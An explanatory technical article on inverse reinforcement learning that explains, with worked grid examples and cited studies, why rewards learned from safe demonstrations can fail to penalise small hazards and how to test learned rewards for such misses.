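# Why a reward learned from demonstrations can miss small hazards, and what to do about it

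## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. An expert performs a task, someone records each run as a sequence of states and actions (a demonstration), and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which those runs score well. A planner can then use the learned reward to act in situations the expert never met. The idea comes from control theory. Kalman asked in 1964 which function a given control law optimises (Scobee and Sastry, 2019, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ng and Russell applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

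A policy learned entirely from safe demonstrations can still be dangerous. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an example on an 8 × 8 grid with a few unsafe cells. All 10,000 demonstrations reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell, but the learned policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert's own policy. The goal stood out clearly in the learned reward, but the unsafe cells had almost the same reward as the cells around them.

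### A grid with one hazard

IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves step by step through a set of states. A six-cell grid is enough to show the model's parts. The numbers used for the grid, here and below, are made up.

| ordinary, −1 | ordinary, −1 | ordinary, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| **start**, −1 | **hazard**, −10 | **goal**, +10 |

The states are the six cells. The actions are to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. Transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each cell after each action. Here every move succeeds, whereas on Zhou and Li's grid the agent moved at random 20% of the time. The reward is the number in each cell, which the agent collects on every step it spends there. A discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward at step t by γ^t. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal.

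A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the discounted reward it collects on average, and an optimal policy has the highest value. On this grid, the route straight through the hazard takes two moves and collects −1 at the start, −10 × 0.9 in the hazard and 10 × 0.81 at the goal, for a total of −1.9. The route around the hazard, along the top row, takes four moves and collects −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 6.561, or about 3.12, so the optimal policy takes this route.

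A hazard is a state or small region the agent should not enter. Its reward contrast (not a standard term) is the reward of the ordinary neighbouring cells minus the hazard's reward, here −1 − (−10) = 9. The detour loss is the reward the agent gives up by going around the hazard. If the hazard had the same reward as an ordinary cell, the straight route would bring 6.2. The detour brings 3.12, so the detour loss is about 3.08.

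These two quantities determine the planner's route. The agent would reach the hazard at step 1, where the contrast is multiplied by 0.9, so going around is better only if 0.9 × contrast exceeds 3.08, which means a contrast above roughly 3.4. A learned reward can therefore be quite wrong about the hazard and still lead the agent around it, as long as the learned contrast is above that threshold. But a learned contrast of 3 sends the agent through the hazard, just as a contrast of zero would.

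When a move can take the agent somewhere it did not intend to go, the useful measure is the entry probability, which is the chance that a policy reaches the hazard within a stated number of steps. The 82.6% and 24.6% above are entry probabilities.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying actions

Writing a reward by hand is harder than it looks. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well.

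One could skip the reward and train a model to copy the expert's action in each state, but new runs differ from the recorded ones. Highway traffic, for example, is different every time, so replaying a recorded trajectory fails. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng tested a simple form of copying on a 128 × 128 grid where 30% of moves went astray. Their copying program repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and acted randomly elsewhere. Their IRL method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. The comparison somewhat favours IRL, because the learner's features were the same 16 × 16 blocks of cells that the experimenters had used to build the true reward, and modern imitation methods generalise much better than that copying program did. Still, IRL has a real advantage because a reward describes the task compactly. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement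 Learning* (2018) notes that a reward remains a useful basis even when another agent's problem contains additional states.

This can be dangerous because a planner also uses the learned reward in cells that the expert never entered, where the data may barely constrain it. Many rewards fit any given behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Gleave and Toyer (2022) separate the harmless ambiguities from the others in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless because it never changes the optimal policy. Many other differences do change it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited, such as a hazard that every demonstration avoids.

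### Linear rewards and feature expectations

To narrow the search, the classic methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state: R(s) = w·f(s), where f(s) is a list of numbers describing state s and w is a list of unknown weights. For the small grid, we can use three features, each 1 or 0, that indicate whether a cell is ordinary, a hazard, or the goal. The true weights are then (−1, −10, 10).

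The feature expectations of a policy, written μ, are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average. For the route along the top row, the agent is in ordinary cells at steps 0 to 3 and at the goal at step 4:

- ordinary: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439
- hazard: 0
- goal: 0.9⁴ = 0.656

The straight route has μ = (1, 0.9, 0.81). Multiplying each vector by the true weights gives the values computed earlier, 3.12 and −1.9. So the value of a policy is w·μ, and two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's reward, provided the features can express that reward.

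### Two ways of fitting a reward

Abbeel and Ng turned this observation into a procedure called apprenticeship learning. It keeps a list of candidate policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights w under which the expert outperforms the best candidate by the widest margin. The norm of w (its length as a vector) is capped at 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights could widen the margin indefinitely. If the margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, the procedure stops. Otherwise, it computes the optimal policy for the new weights, adds it to the list and repeats.

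Here is a complete run on the small grid, with the top-row route as the only demonstration and the straight route as the first candidate:

| Round | Candidate added before this round | Weights (ordinary, hazard, goal) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight through the hazard | (0.94, −0.35, −0.06) | 2.60 |
| 2 | stay at the start for ever | (−0.09, −0.99, 0.11) | 0.66 |
| 3 | go round by the top row | none separates expert and candidates | 0 |

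The algorithm's first guess gives ordinary cells a positive reward, because the expert spent more time in them than the first candidate did. The best policy under that reward never leaves the start. Once this loitering policy is on the list, the weights must also separate the expert from it, which makes the goal attractive. The final weights rank the three features correctly but get their proportions wrong. The true reward makes the hazard as bad as the goal is good, while the learned one makes it nine times as bad. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the procedure need not recover the true reward. They guarantee that at least one policy on the final list earns within ε of the expert, provided the features can express the true reward. If the features cannot, the possible shortfall grows with the largest error at any single state.

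Their driving experiment, also from 2004, shows that safe demonstrations don't always hide a danger. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in a style that put avoiding collisions first, and never hit anything. The learned reward still gave collisions a weight of −0.0767, the most negative of those the paper prints for that style, and the resulting policy hardly ever collided. The simulator had a separate feature for collisions, just as the hazard has its own feature in the table above. The size of the weight is less trustworthy than its sign, though, because it was less than twice the size of the weight for driving off the left side of the road (−0.0439), which seems mild for the driver's top priority.

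The second method starts from a model of the expert as someone who usually, but not always, picks a good route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the probability of a path grow exponentially with its reward:

P(path) ∝ exp(β × reward of the path)

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely. The number β describes how closely the expert sticks to the task. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry write β explicitly, while others absorb it into the reward. The model's name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, because of all the path distributions that match the expert's feature counts, this one adds no further preference between paths.

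The fitting algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes how often an expert with those weights would visit each state, and compares the resulting feature counts with those in the demonstrations. It raises the weight of any feature whose count is higher in the demonstrations than the model predicts, lowers the weight of any whose count is lower, and repeats until the counts agree. Suppose that only the two routes on the small grid exist, that β is 1, and that the first guess gives the hazard the same weight as an ordinary cell, −1. The straight route is then worth 3.08 more than the detour, so the model gives it a probability of about 96%, and the expected discounted hazard count is 0.86. The count in the demonstrations is zero. Holding the other weights fixed, subtracting the full difference lowers the hazard's weight to −1.86 and the probability of the straight route to 91%. Further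 rounds lower both, but the expected count never quite reaches zero, so the hazard's final weight depends on the stopping rule or a penalty on large weights.

Again, the correction applies directly to the hazard's reward because the hazard has its own feature. If the hazard shared features with safe cells, every step would change their rewards too. Real applications rarely have a feature for each place. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described the segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns, so the model had no separate weight for a single dangerous junction.

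The path formula is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. Otherwise it can overestimate an agent's willingness to take risks, which is a problem for work on hazards. In Gleave and Toyer's example, an agent can take a sure route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of only log 2 (about 0.69). If discounting is steep enough, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, even though the shortcut is worth about −50 on average. The remedy is to maximise causal entropy, which conditions each action only on what the agent knows when it acts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still builds on this version, and also starts from the premise that trajectories generally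 do not determine a unique reward.

### Low true contrast and low learned contrast

Suppose a learner returns a reward of −3 for the hazard on the small grid, a contrast of 2. This contrast is below the bar of 3.4, so the planner's route goes straight through the hazard. Whether the learner has made a mistake depends on the true reward.

If the true reward of the hazard is also −3, the learner is right. The straight route is worth 4.4 and the detour 3.12, so an optimal expert would take the straight route. Anyone who objects is applying a safety standard that is not part of the expert's reward, and more demonstrations will not add it. They would have to impose the standard separately, for example as a constraint, which is a rule that holds however much reward the agent could earn by breaking it.

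If the true reward is −10, the learner has missed the hazard. The planner picks the same route, but the agent earns −1.9 where the expert would have earned 3.12. Better data or better features can help in this case, because the expert's reward does contain the missing information.

In principle, the demonstrations distinguish the two cases, because the expert walks through the hazard in one and goes round it in the other. Selective recording can erase that difference. If the expert with the mild true reward of −3 chooses routes by the exponential formula with β = 1, they go round in about 22% of runs. A careful data collector might keep only those runs, and the recordings would then look exactly like those of an expert with a strongly negative reward for the hazard.

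Zhou and Li identify two sources of trouble, an expert whose own policy is risky and a lack of recorded failures, and their grid has both. The expert's policy was optimal for the true reward and still had an entry probability of 24.6%, although the same paper reports a policy for that grid with 4.2%. Optimizing the true reward therefore meant taking a fair amount of risk for other gains. Ten thousand full-length runs of the expert's policy would have included about 2,460 entries, but the demonstrations contained none, so they must have been a favourable selection or much shorter than 64 steps. The rise from 24.6% to 82.6% was a failure of learning, because the true reward marked the worst cells clearly and the learned one did not.

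## How to tell that a learned reward has missed a hazard

Zhou and Li's 8 × 8 grid is a good test case because they knew the true reward and could calculate how often each policy would go wrong. The agent starts in the upper-left corner and heads for the lower-right corner. Two cells have the highest reward and two have the lowest, and Zhou and Li marked some regions as unsafe. The learner sees each cell through four features. Each feature peaks at one of the four highest- or lowest-reward cells and falls with the squared distance from it.

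After 10,000 safe demonstrations, the learned reward barely distinguished the unsafe cells from the others, and the probability of entering an unsafe cell was 82.6%, compared with 24.6% for the expert. If the risk were spread evenly over the 64 steps, it would be about 2.7% per step, versus about 0.4% for the expert.

The same paper reports similar failures on two standard control tasks, with 2,000 safe demonstrations each. In the cart-pole task, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a state is unsafe if the pole leans more than 20° while the cart is well off centre on the same side. The learned policy had a 49.1% chance of reaching such a state. In the mountain-car task, a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a speed limit near both edges. The learned policy had a 69.2% chance of exceeding the limit. These results are weaker evidence about learned rewards than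 the grid result, because the paper doesn't give the experts' chance of reaching an unsafe state, the transition probabilities came from a model built on sampled data, and the algorithm had not converged after 50 rounds on mountain-car.

In each of these cases, the user could not have spotted the missed hazard from the demonstrations. Spotting it requires checking the learned reward and the policy it produces, and the easiest check takes only a little arithmetic.

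### Compare the contrast with the detour loss

As on the six-cell grid, a planner whose moves always succeed goes through a hazard when the detour loss exceeds the discounted contrast. Suppose there is no discounting, each ordinary step has a reward of -1, and the learned contrast is 3. If the detour adds two steps, the detour loss is 2 and the planner goes round the hazard. If a wall makes the detour six steps longer than the straight route, the detour loss is 6 and the planner goes through the hazard. The same learned reward is therefore safe on the first map and unsafe on the second.

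This means a learned reward can't be certified for every environment. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue more generally that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned and true rewards. They conclude that performance can't be bounded without some knowledge of the environment where the agent will act. For a hazard, the designer needs to know the longest detour the agent is likely to face.

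The contrast and the detour loss both have to be calculated from the learned reward, because its scale is arbitrary. The apprenticeship-learning run on the six-cell grid ended with weights of −0.09 for ordinary cells, −0.99 for the hazard and 0.11 for the goal. The contrast between the hazard and an ordinary cell is only 0.9, far below the threshold of 3.4 that applied to the true reward. But the detour loss also shrinks, to about 0.16, which is well below the contrast, so the planner goes round the hazard. If the hazard is two cells wide, the contrast counts once for each step the agent would spend inside.

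When a learned reward depends on the move as well as the cell, it is safer to compare total rewards for whole routes. For example, a reward could subtract 5 for stepping into the hazard and add 5 for stepping out. With no discounting, these cancel and don't affect the planner's choice of route, although a map of entry penalties would show a large penalty at the hazard. This is an example of potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

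Random moves make the comparison less reliable. If an agent walking beside a hazard has a 5% chance of slipping into it, and staying one cell further away takes one extra step, the planner multiplies the contrast by only 0.05. The contrast must then exceed 20 before the planner chooses the extra step. A contrast of 10 is enough to stop the agent from walking straight through a hazard that it could avoid with a short detour, but not enough to stop it from walking along the edge. This may partly explain why even the expert on the 8 × 8 grid ran a considerable risk.

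### Calculate the entry probability

The entry probability takes all such slips into account. To calculate it, fix the policy and let h_k(s) be the chance of reaching a hazard within k steps from state s. For k = 0, this is 1 in a hazard and 0 everywhere else. For larger k, it stays at 1 in a hazard and at 0 in a goal that ends the run. In any other state,

h_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × h_{k−1}(s′)

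where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and π(s) is the action the policy picks in s. In words, the chance of trouble within k steps is the average of the chances within k − 1 steps from wherever the agent lands next.

A simple example has three states: an ordinary cell, a hazard and a goal. At each step from the ordinary cell, the policy reaches the goal with probability 0.3, enters the hazard with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays in the ordinary cell. The recursion is then h_k = 0.1 + 0.6 × h_{k−1}, with h_0 = 0.

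| Steps allowed | Calculation | Entry probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.16 | 19.6% |
| 4 | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.196 | 21.8% |
| no limit | 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) | 25% |

A 10% risk per step becomes a 25% risk per run, and it stays that low only because the agent eventually reaches the goal. An agent that faced a 1% risk at every step would have a 47% chance of entering the hazard within 64 steps, so an entry probability means little without the number of steps it covers.

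Zhou and Li define the same quantity as the sum of the probabilities of all paths that reach an unsafe state for the first time within 64 steps. They write the safety requirement as a formula in a logic for probabilistic systems and evaluate it with a program called a model checker. This took about 1.4 seconds on the 8 × 8 grid.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, one can instead run the learned policy many times in a simulator and count the runs that enter the hazard. Even if none do, it takes 299 runs to show with 95% confidence that the probability of entering it in a given run is below 1%.

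A high entry probability is evidence of a missed hazard only if it is well above the expert's on the same map and over the same number of steps. In practice the expert's policy is usually unknown, and estimating its risk from the demonstrations can mislead badly, as on Zhou and Li's grid, where the estimate would have been zero. A low entry probability can also mislead, since an agent that never leaves a safe starting cell has an entry probability of zero. The entry probability should therefore always be considered together with how well the policy does the task.

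### Move the start and the goal

Both calculations so far apply to one task, and a learned reward can pass them just because the hazard is never in the agent's way in that task. Suppose that on the six-cell grid all demonstrations run along the top row, from the left corner to the right, and the hazard is in the middle of the bottom row. A planner with a learned contrast of zero would reproduce every demonstration. But if the start and goal were moved to the bottom corners, the same planner would cross the hazard, because that is the shortest route.

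The next test is to start the agent near the hazard and put the goal on the other side. The user can then measure the contrast by adding walls to lengthen the detour gradually, even if the reward is a neural network that nobody can interpret. On a square grid, detours between two fixed cells grow by two steps at a time. If the agent goes round when the detour adds two steps and goes through when it adds four, the learned contrast is worth between two and four ordinary steps. The user can then decide whether that is enough. Moving the goal requires a reward that can move with it. If the reward is tied to fixed positions, as on Zhou and Li's grid, the user can still move the start and add walls.

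*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives a small example of how changing the starting cell can reveal a problem with a learned reward. The grid has white cells, red cells and a goal in the centre. The learner gets a single demonstration from one starting cell, which shows that red is worse than white but not by how much. The reward that best fits the demonstration makes red only marginally worse. From a second starting cell, the policy based on this reward takes a less cautious route than a policy that allows for the possibility that red is much worse.

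The test should also train a new policy from scratch. Many learning methods train the reward and a policy together, and that policy can behave well even if the reward would not teach a new policy to do the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study what happens when a learned reward is reused to train randomly initialised policies, and call the resulting problems relearning failures. The original policy may avoid a hazard because of what it learned earlier in training, while a new policy has only the learned reward to train on.

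New kinds of objects are harder to test for than new positions. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting learned rewards to new situations, warns that a reward fitted to demonstrations with particular objects may respond unpredictably to states with unfamiliar ones. Varying the start and goal on the original map would not reveal this problem, so the test maps should include unfamiliar hazards if the agent is likely to meet them.

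The most systematic recent version of this approach is in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). They plan with the learned reward in many environments that share the true reward but differ in their transition probabilities. In each one, they measure how much less true reward the resulting policy earns than the optimal policy, and they report the largest loss. The largest loss is more useful here than the average, which would hide a single environment where the agent walks into danger.

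In one experiment, researchers learned rewards from 100 demonstrations, with ten training environments available, and tested them on 1,000 unseen environments. Standard IRL had a worst-case loss of 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment. When the learner could choose which environment to see the expert in next, the worst-case loss was about 0.03. With a more uneven set of training environments, the losses were 0.24 and 0.13, respectively.

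Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but that no training environment reveals, so more demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce it. A hazard that was never worth avoiding in any training environment is a good example. Their experiments provide less evidence about hazards, because they used random environments with 20 states and mazes with 49, and the mazes rewarded goals but had no dangerous cells. The measure also requires the true reward, so it can evaluate a learning method in simulation but not a reward learned from a human driver.

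### Why average error is a poor test

Even when the true reward is known, the average difference between it and the learned reward can hide a missed hazard. Suppose that a learned reward for a 64-cell grid is exact in 62 cells and wrong by 10 in the two hazard cells. The mean error is 20 ÷ 64, or about 0.31. If we weight each cell by how often the demonstrators visited it, the mean error is zero, because they never entered the hazard cells.

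The mean error can also be lower for a reward that leads to worse behaviour. On the six-cell grid, doubling every true reward gives a mean error of 4 but does not change the agent's behaviour. Raising the hazard's reward from −10 to −1 gives a mean error of 1.5 and makes the agent go through the hazard.

Some distances between rewards avoid this second problem. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one called EPIC, which removes any potential-based shaping from the two rewards, then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2), so it runs from 0 to 1, and rescaling either reward doesn't change it. In that paper's maze experiment, learned rewards with a low distance from the true reward led to high returns in a test maze that the learner had not seen.

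The sample of moves still matters a great deal. Suppose the 64-cell grid has one goal worth 10, two hazards worth −11 and 61 ordinary cells worth −1, and the learned reward gives the hazards −1 as well. If the sample includes moves into every cell equally often, the correlation is 0.63 and the EPIC distance is 0.43, which is a clear warning. If it includes only moves into cells the demonstrators visited, the distance is zero. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports that EPIC gave similar values for samples from a random policy, an expert or a mixture of the two, but that finding doesn't help when a cell is missing from the sample.

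Missing moves are normal in practice. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves if any cell can lead to any other, while an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. They show that these gaps distort EPIC, and propose a distance that is less affected by them. Their method makes better use of the sampled moves but does not supply the reward of a hazard that nobody sampled, so one still has to add moves into and out of the hazard.

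If the true reward is unknown, a person can compare routes instead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures whether a reward ranks pairs of trajectories in the same order as a human does. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

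This score can also hide a missed hazard if most of the pairs have nothing to do with it. Suppose a person compares ten pairs of routes and the learned reward matches the person's preference on nine. The tenth pair has two routes of equal length, one through the hazard, and the reward ranks them equal. The score is 9 ÷ √(10 × 9), or about 0.95, even though the reward gives the hazard no weight. It is better to score the hazard pairs separately and to include pairs where the safe route is longer, since these show how long a detour the person considers worthwhile.

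### Put a bound on the possible loss

The tests above use a single learned reward, but a policy may do well under most of the rewards that fit the demonstrations and terribly under a few. Brown and Niekum's bound accounts for this uncertainty without requiring the true reward.

The method builds on Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of picking one. It models the expert much as maximum-entropy IRL does, but action by action, with a parameter c in the role of β. All sets of weights whose absolute values sum to 1 start out equally likely, and the demonstrations then make some more probable than others. A sampling algorithm draws many rewards from the resulting distribution. For each one, the method calculates how much the policy under test loses compared with the policy that is optimal for that reward. It then sorts the losses and takes a high quantile,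 called the Value-at-Risk, adding a small margin because the sample is finite.

Suppose we test the policy that walks straight through the hazard on the six-cell grid. We draw 1,000 rewards, without rescaling the weights, to keep the numbers familiar. In 920 of them the hazard is mild and the straight route is optimal, so the loss is zero. In the other 80 the hazard is worth −10 and the loss is 5.02. The average loss is only 0.40. For a 95% confidence bound on the 95% Value-at-Risk, the method takes the 961st loss in ascending order, which is 5.02. For the same confidence bound on the 90% Value-at-Risk, it takes the 916th, which is zero. Whether the bound reveals an 8% chance of a serious hazard therefore depends on the quantile the user chooses.

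Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids. With the 95% quantile, it was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases. It was also far tighter than an older theoretical bound, which would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what theirs gave after one. However, they drew the true weights at random from the same range that the method treats as equally likely, which favours the method.

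Their driving experiment is closer to the problem of a rare hazard. From a single collision-free demonstration, they ranked three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. A simpler bound, based on the largest difference in feature counts between the policy and the demonstration, ranked the safe driver last.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound on loss | Value-at-Risk bound on loss |
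|---|---|---|---|
| safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound fails for much the same reason as average error. The car is always in some lane but only occasionally collides, so differences in lane choice outweigh differences in collisions. The Value-at-Risk bound gives the correct order because it also depends on which actions the demonstrator chose and what the alternatives would have led to.

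A large bound also helps the user find the problem. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if a policy has a substantial probability of a large loss, it also has a substantial probability of choosing a poor action in at least one state. The user can look for that state and ask the expert what to do there.

A small bound deserves more suspicion because it depends on several assumptions, including the value of c and the model of the expert. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, values of c up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but at 50 the method gave the demonstrations too much weight and often underestimated the loss. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) notes that its model of the expert tends to favour shaped rewards, and suggests that a different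 one might work better when the true reward is sparse, meaning zero in most states. The model also assumes that the recorded actions are typical of the expert, so discarding the risky runs will distort the result.

For a small hazard, the most important assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the hazard has the same features as ordinary cells, every reward the method samples will treat it as an ordinary cell. The bound can then be close to zero even for a policy that enters the hazard, and more samples will not fix this. The entry probability does not depend on the reward's features, so it would still reveal the problem if the hazard's location is known.

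## How much safe demonstrations reveal about a hazard

When an expert goes round a hazard they could have gone through, the demonstration gives evidence about the hazard. The strength of that evidence depends on how attractive the direct route was, and the fitting method determines how much of it the learned reward reflects. The examples below give the hazard its own feature or reward, so the learner can distinguish it from the surrounding cells, and they leave out discounting unless stated otherwise. A learner can still miss a hazard under these favourable conditions.

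### Margin methods favour features with large totals

The first round of apprenticeship learning has only one candidate policy, so the widest-margin weight vector points from the candidate's feature expectations towards the expert's. A feature gets a large weight if the two policies accumulate very different totals of it, however good or bad the feature is.

Suppose there are two features, one for the goal and one for the hazard, and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. The expert accumulates 60 on the goal feature and 0 on the hazard feature, while the first candidate accumulates 20 and 2. The differences are 40 and −2. Dividing both by the length of the difference vector, √(40² + 2²) = 40.05, gives weights of about (0.999, −0.05). One step at the goal therefore adds twenty times as much reward as one step in the hazard subtracts.

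The best policy under these weights may well cut through the hazard to reach the goal sooner. Suppose it accumulates 61 on the goal and 1 on the hazard, so that it gains about 1 from the goal and loses 0.05 from the hazard. Another round would correct this, because the expert now trails the new candidate on the goal and beats it only on the hazard, so the weights that best separate the expert from both candidates are about (−0.02, −1.00). But the margin has dropped from 40 to 1.02. The search would continue if the tolerance were 0.5, but with a tolerance of 10 it would end, and the policy that cuts through the hazard would count as a match for the expert.

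Zhou and Li list a tolerance of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99 for their experiments. At that discount, a feature that equals 1 at every step totals 100, while a brief crossing of a hazard adds only a few units. A policy could therefore enter the hazard on every run and still be within tolerance. This may explain why the learned reward on their 8 × 8 grid picked out the goal but missed the unsafe cells. However, Zhou and Li don't say whether this introductory example used the same settings, and its features are smooth bumps covering many cells, so their totals are less simple than those above. The cart-pole result fits this explanation, since ordinary apprenticeship learning stopped after two rounds, which left little room for correction. On mountain-car it never met the tolerance in 50 rounds, so early stopping cannot explain that failure.

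Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't rule out such a policy. Under the guarantee, the learned policy's return is within ε of the expert's when the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. Even if the hazard's true weight is −1, a policy can spend ten discounted steps there and lose only 10.

A tighter tolerance needs more data. Suppose a policy enters the hazard for one step, around step 20, in 10% more runs than the expert does. The hazard totals then differ by 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.08, so the tolerance has to be below 0.08 to register the difference. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations m is enough to reach a tolerance ε with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features:

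m ≥ 2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k ÷ δ)

With four features and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 4,060 demonstrations for a tolerance of 10 and about 63 million for a tolerance of 0.08. These figures cover the worst case, and far fewer demonstrations may be enough in practice. But halving the tolerance will take roughly four times as many, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

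The later rounds can work well if the user runs them. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds in their driving experiment and then chose a policy by inspection. For the careful driving style, the collision weight was more than twice the right-lane weight, although the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane.

### A penalty on large rewards keeps out-of-the-way cells near zero

Maximum-entropy IRL doesn't have this particular problem, because it corrects each feature separately. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) describes it as a way to find a "most non-committal" reward among the many consistent with the demonstrations. If nobody entered a hazard in the demonstrations, a non-committal reward can stay close to zero there.

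Suppose every cell has its own reward. If no demonstration visits a cell, the correction to its reward (the gradient) is −D, where D is the number of visits per run that the model predicts. In practice, people often add a penalty on large rewards, such as (λ/2)r² for a cell with reward r. The downward push D then balances the pull of the penalty when

r = −D ÷ λ

So the learned reward depends on how often the model predicts the agent will visit the cell. Consider two hazards that every demonstration avoids. One lies on the direct route between the start and the goal, and going round it has a detour loss of 2. The other lies away from the likely routes. With β = 1 and no contrast, the model predicts that the agent will visit the first hazard in 88% of runs and the second in 1%. D falls as the hazard's reward falls, so the contrasts below come from solving for D and the hazard's reward together,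 with all other rewards held fixed.

| Penalty λ | Contrast learned for the hazard on the direct route | Contrast learned for the hazard off the likely routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 0.57 |

A planner takes a detour with a loss of 2 only if the contrast is above 2. With the two weaker penalties, it avoids the hazard that lies on the direct route. If the goal later moves so that the other hazard is in the way, the planner goes straight through that hazard at all three penalty settings. The table would be the same even if both true contrasts were 100.

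More demonstrations help if the software applies the penalty once to the whole dataset, because the penalty per run then shrinks as the number of runs grows. With a total penalty of 1, the contrast reaches 2 after four runs for the hazard on the direct route and after nearly 1,500 runs for the other hazard.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* used a different penalty, subtracting λ times the sum of the absolute rewards (the L1 norm). This favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In the maximum-entropy example, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 would raise the contrast on the direct route from 2.90 to 4.20. But it would set the off-route contrast to exactly zero, because a state's reward becomes non-zero only if D there is greater than λ. The L1 penalty therefore suits only hazards that are clearly in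 the way.

Ng and Russell's own method, a linear programme, has a further limit. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses an extended version that maximises the gap, in each state, between the value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action, minus the L1 penalty. Suppose that beside a hazard the expert's action is worth 10, entering the hazard 9 and turning back 8. Lowering the hazard's reward from 0 to −1 widens the gap from 1 to 2. Lowering it further increases the penalty without widening the gap, because turning back is now the next-best action. With the other rewards fixed and λ = 0.5, the hazard's reward would stop at −1, however dangerous the hazard is. Course slides from Brown University (2024) also show a cap on each reward, which the programme needs because its rewards would otherwise be unbounded.

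### A mild hazard takes many runs to detect

The fitting method isn't always to blame, since the demonstrations may simply contain too little information. Take the map with two routes and a detour loss of 2 again, with an expert who chooses between them by the exponential formula with β = 1. If the contrast is c, the chance that the expert crosses the hazard is

P(cross) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(2 − c)))

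The expert crosses with probability 0.881 at a contrast of 0 and 0.818 at a contrast of 0.5, so a user has to detect a difference of about six percentage points. That takes about 230 runs with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True contrast | P(cross) | Runs needed to tell it from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.870 | 7,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 230 |
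| 1 | 0.731 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 8 |

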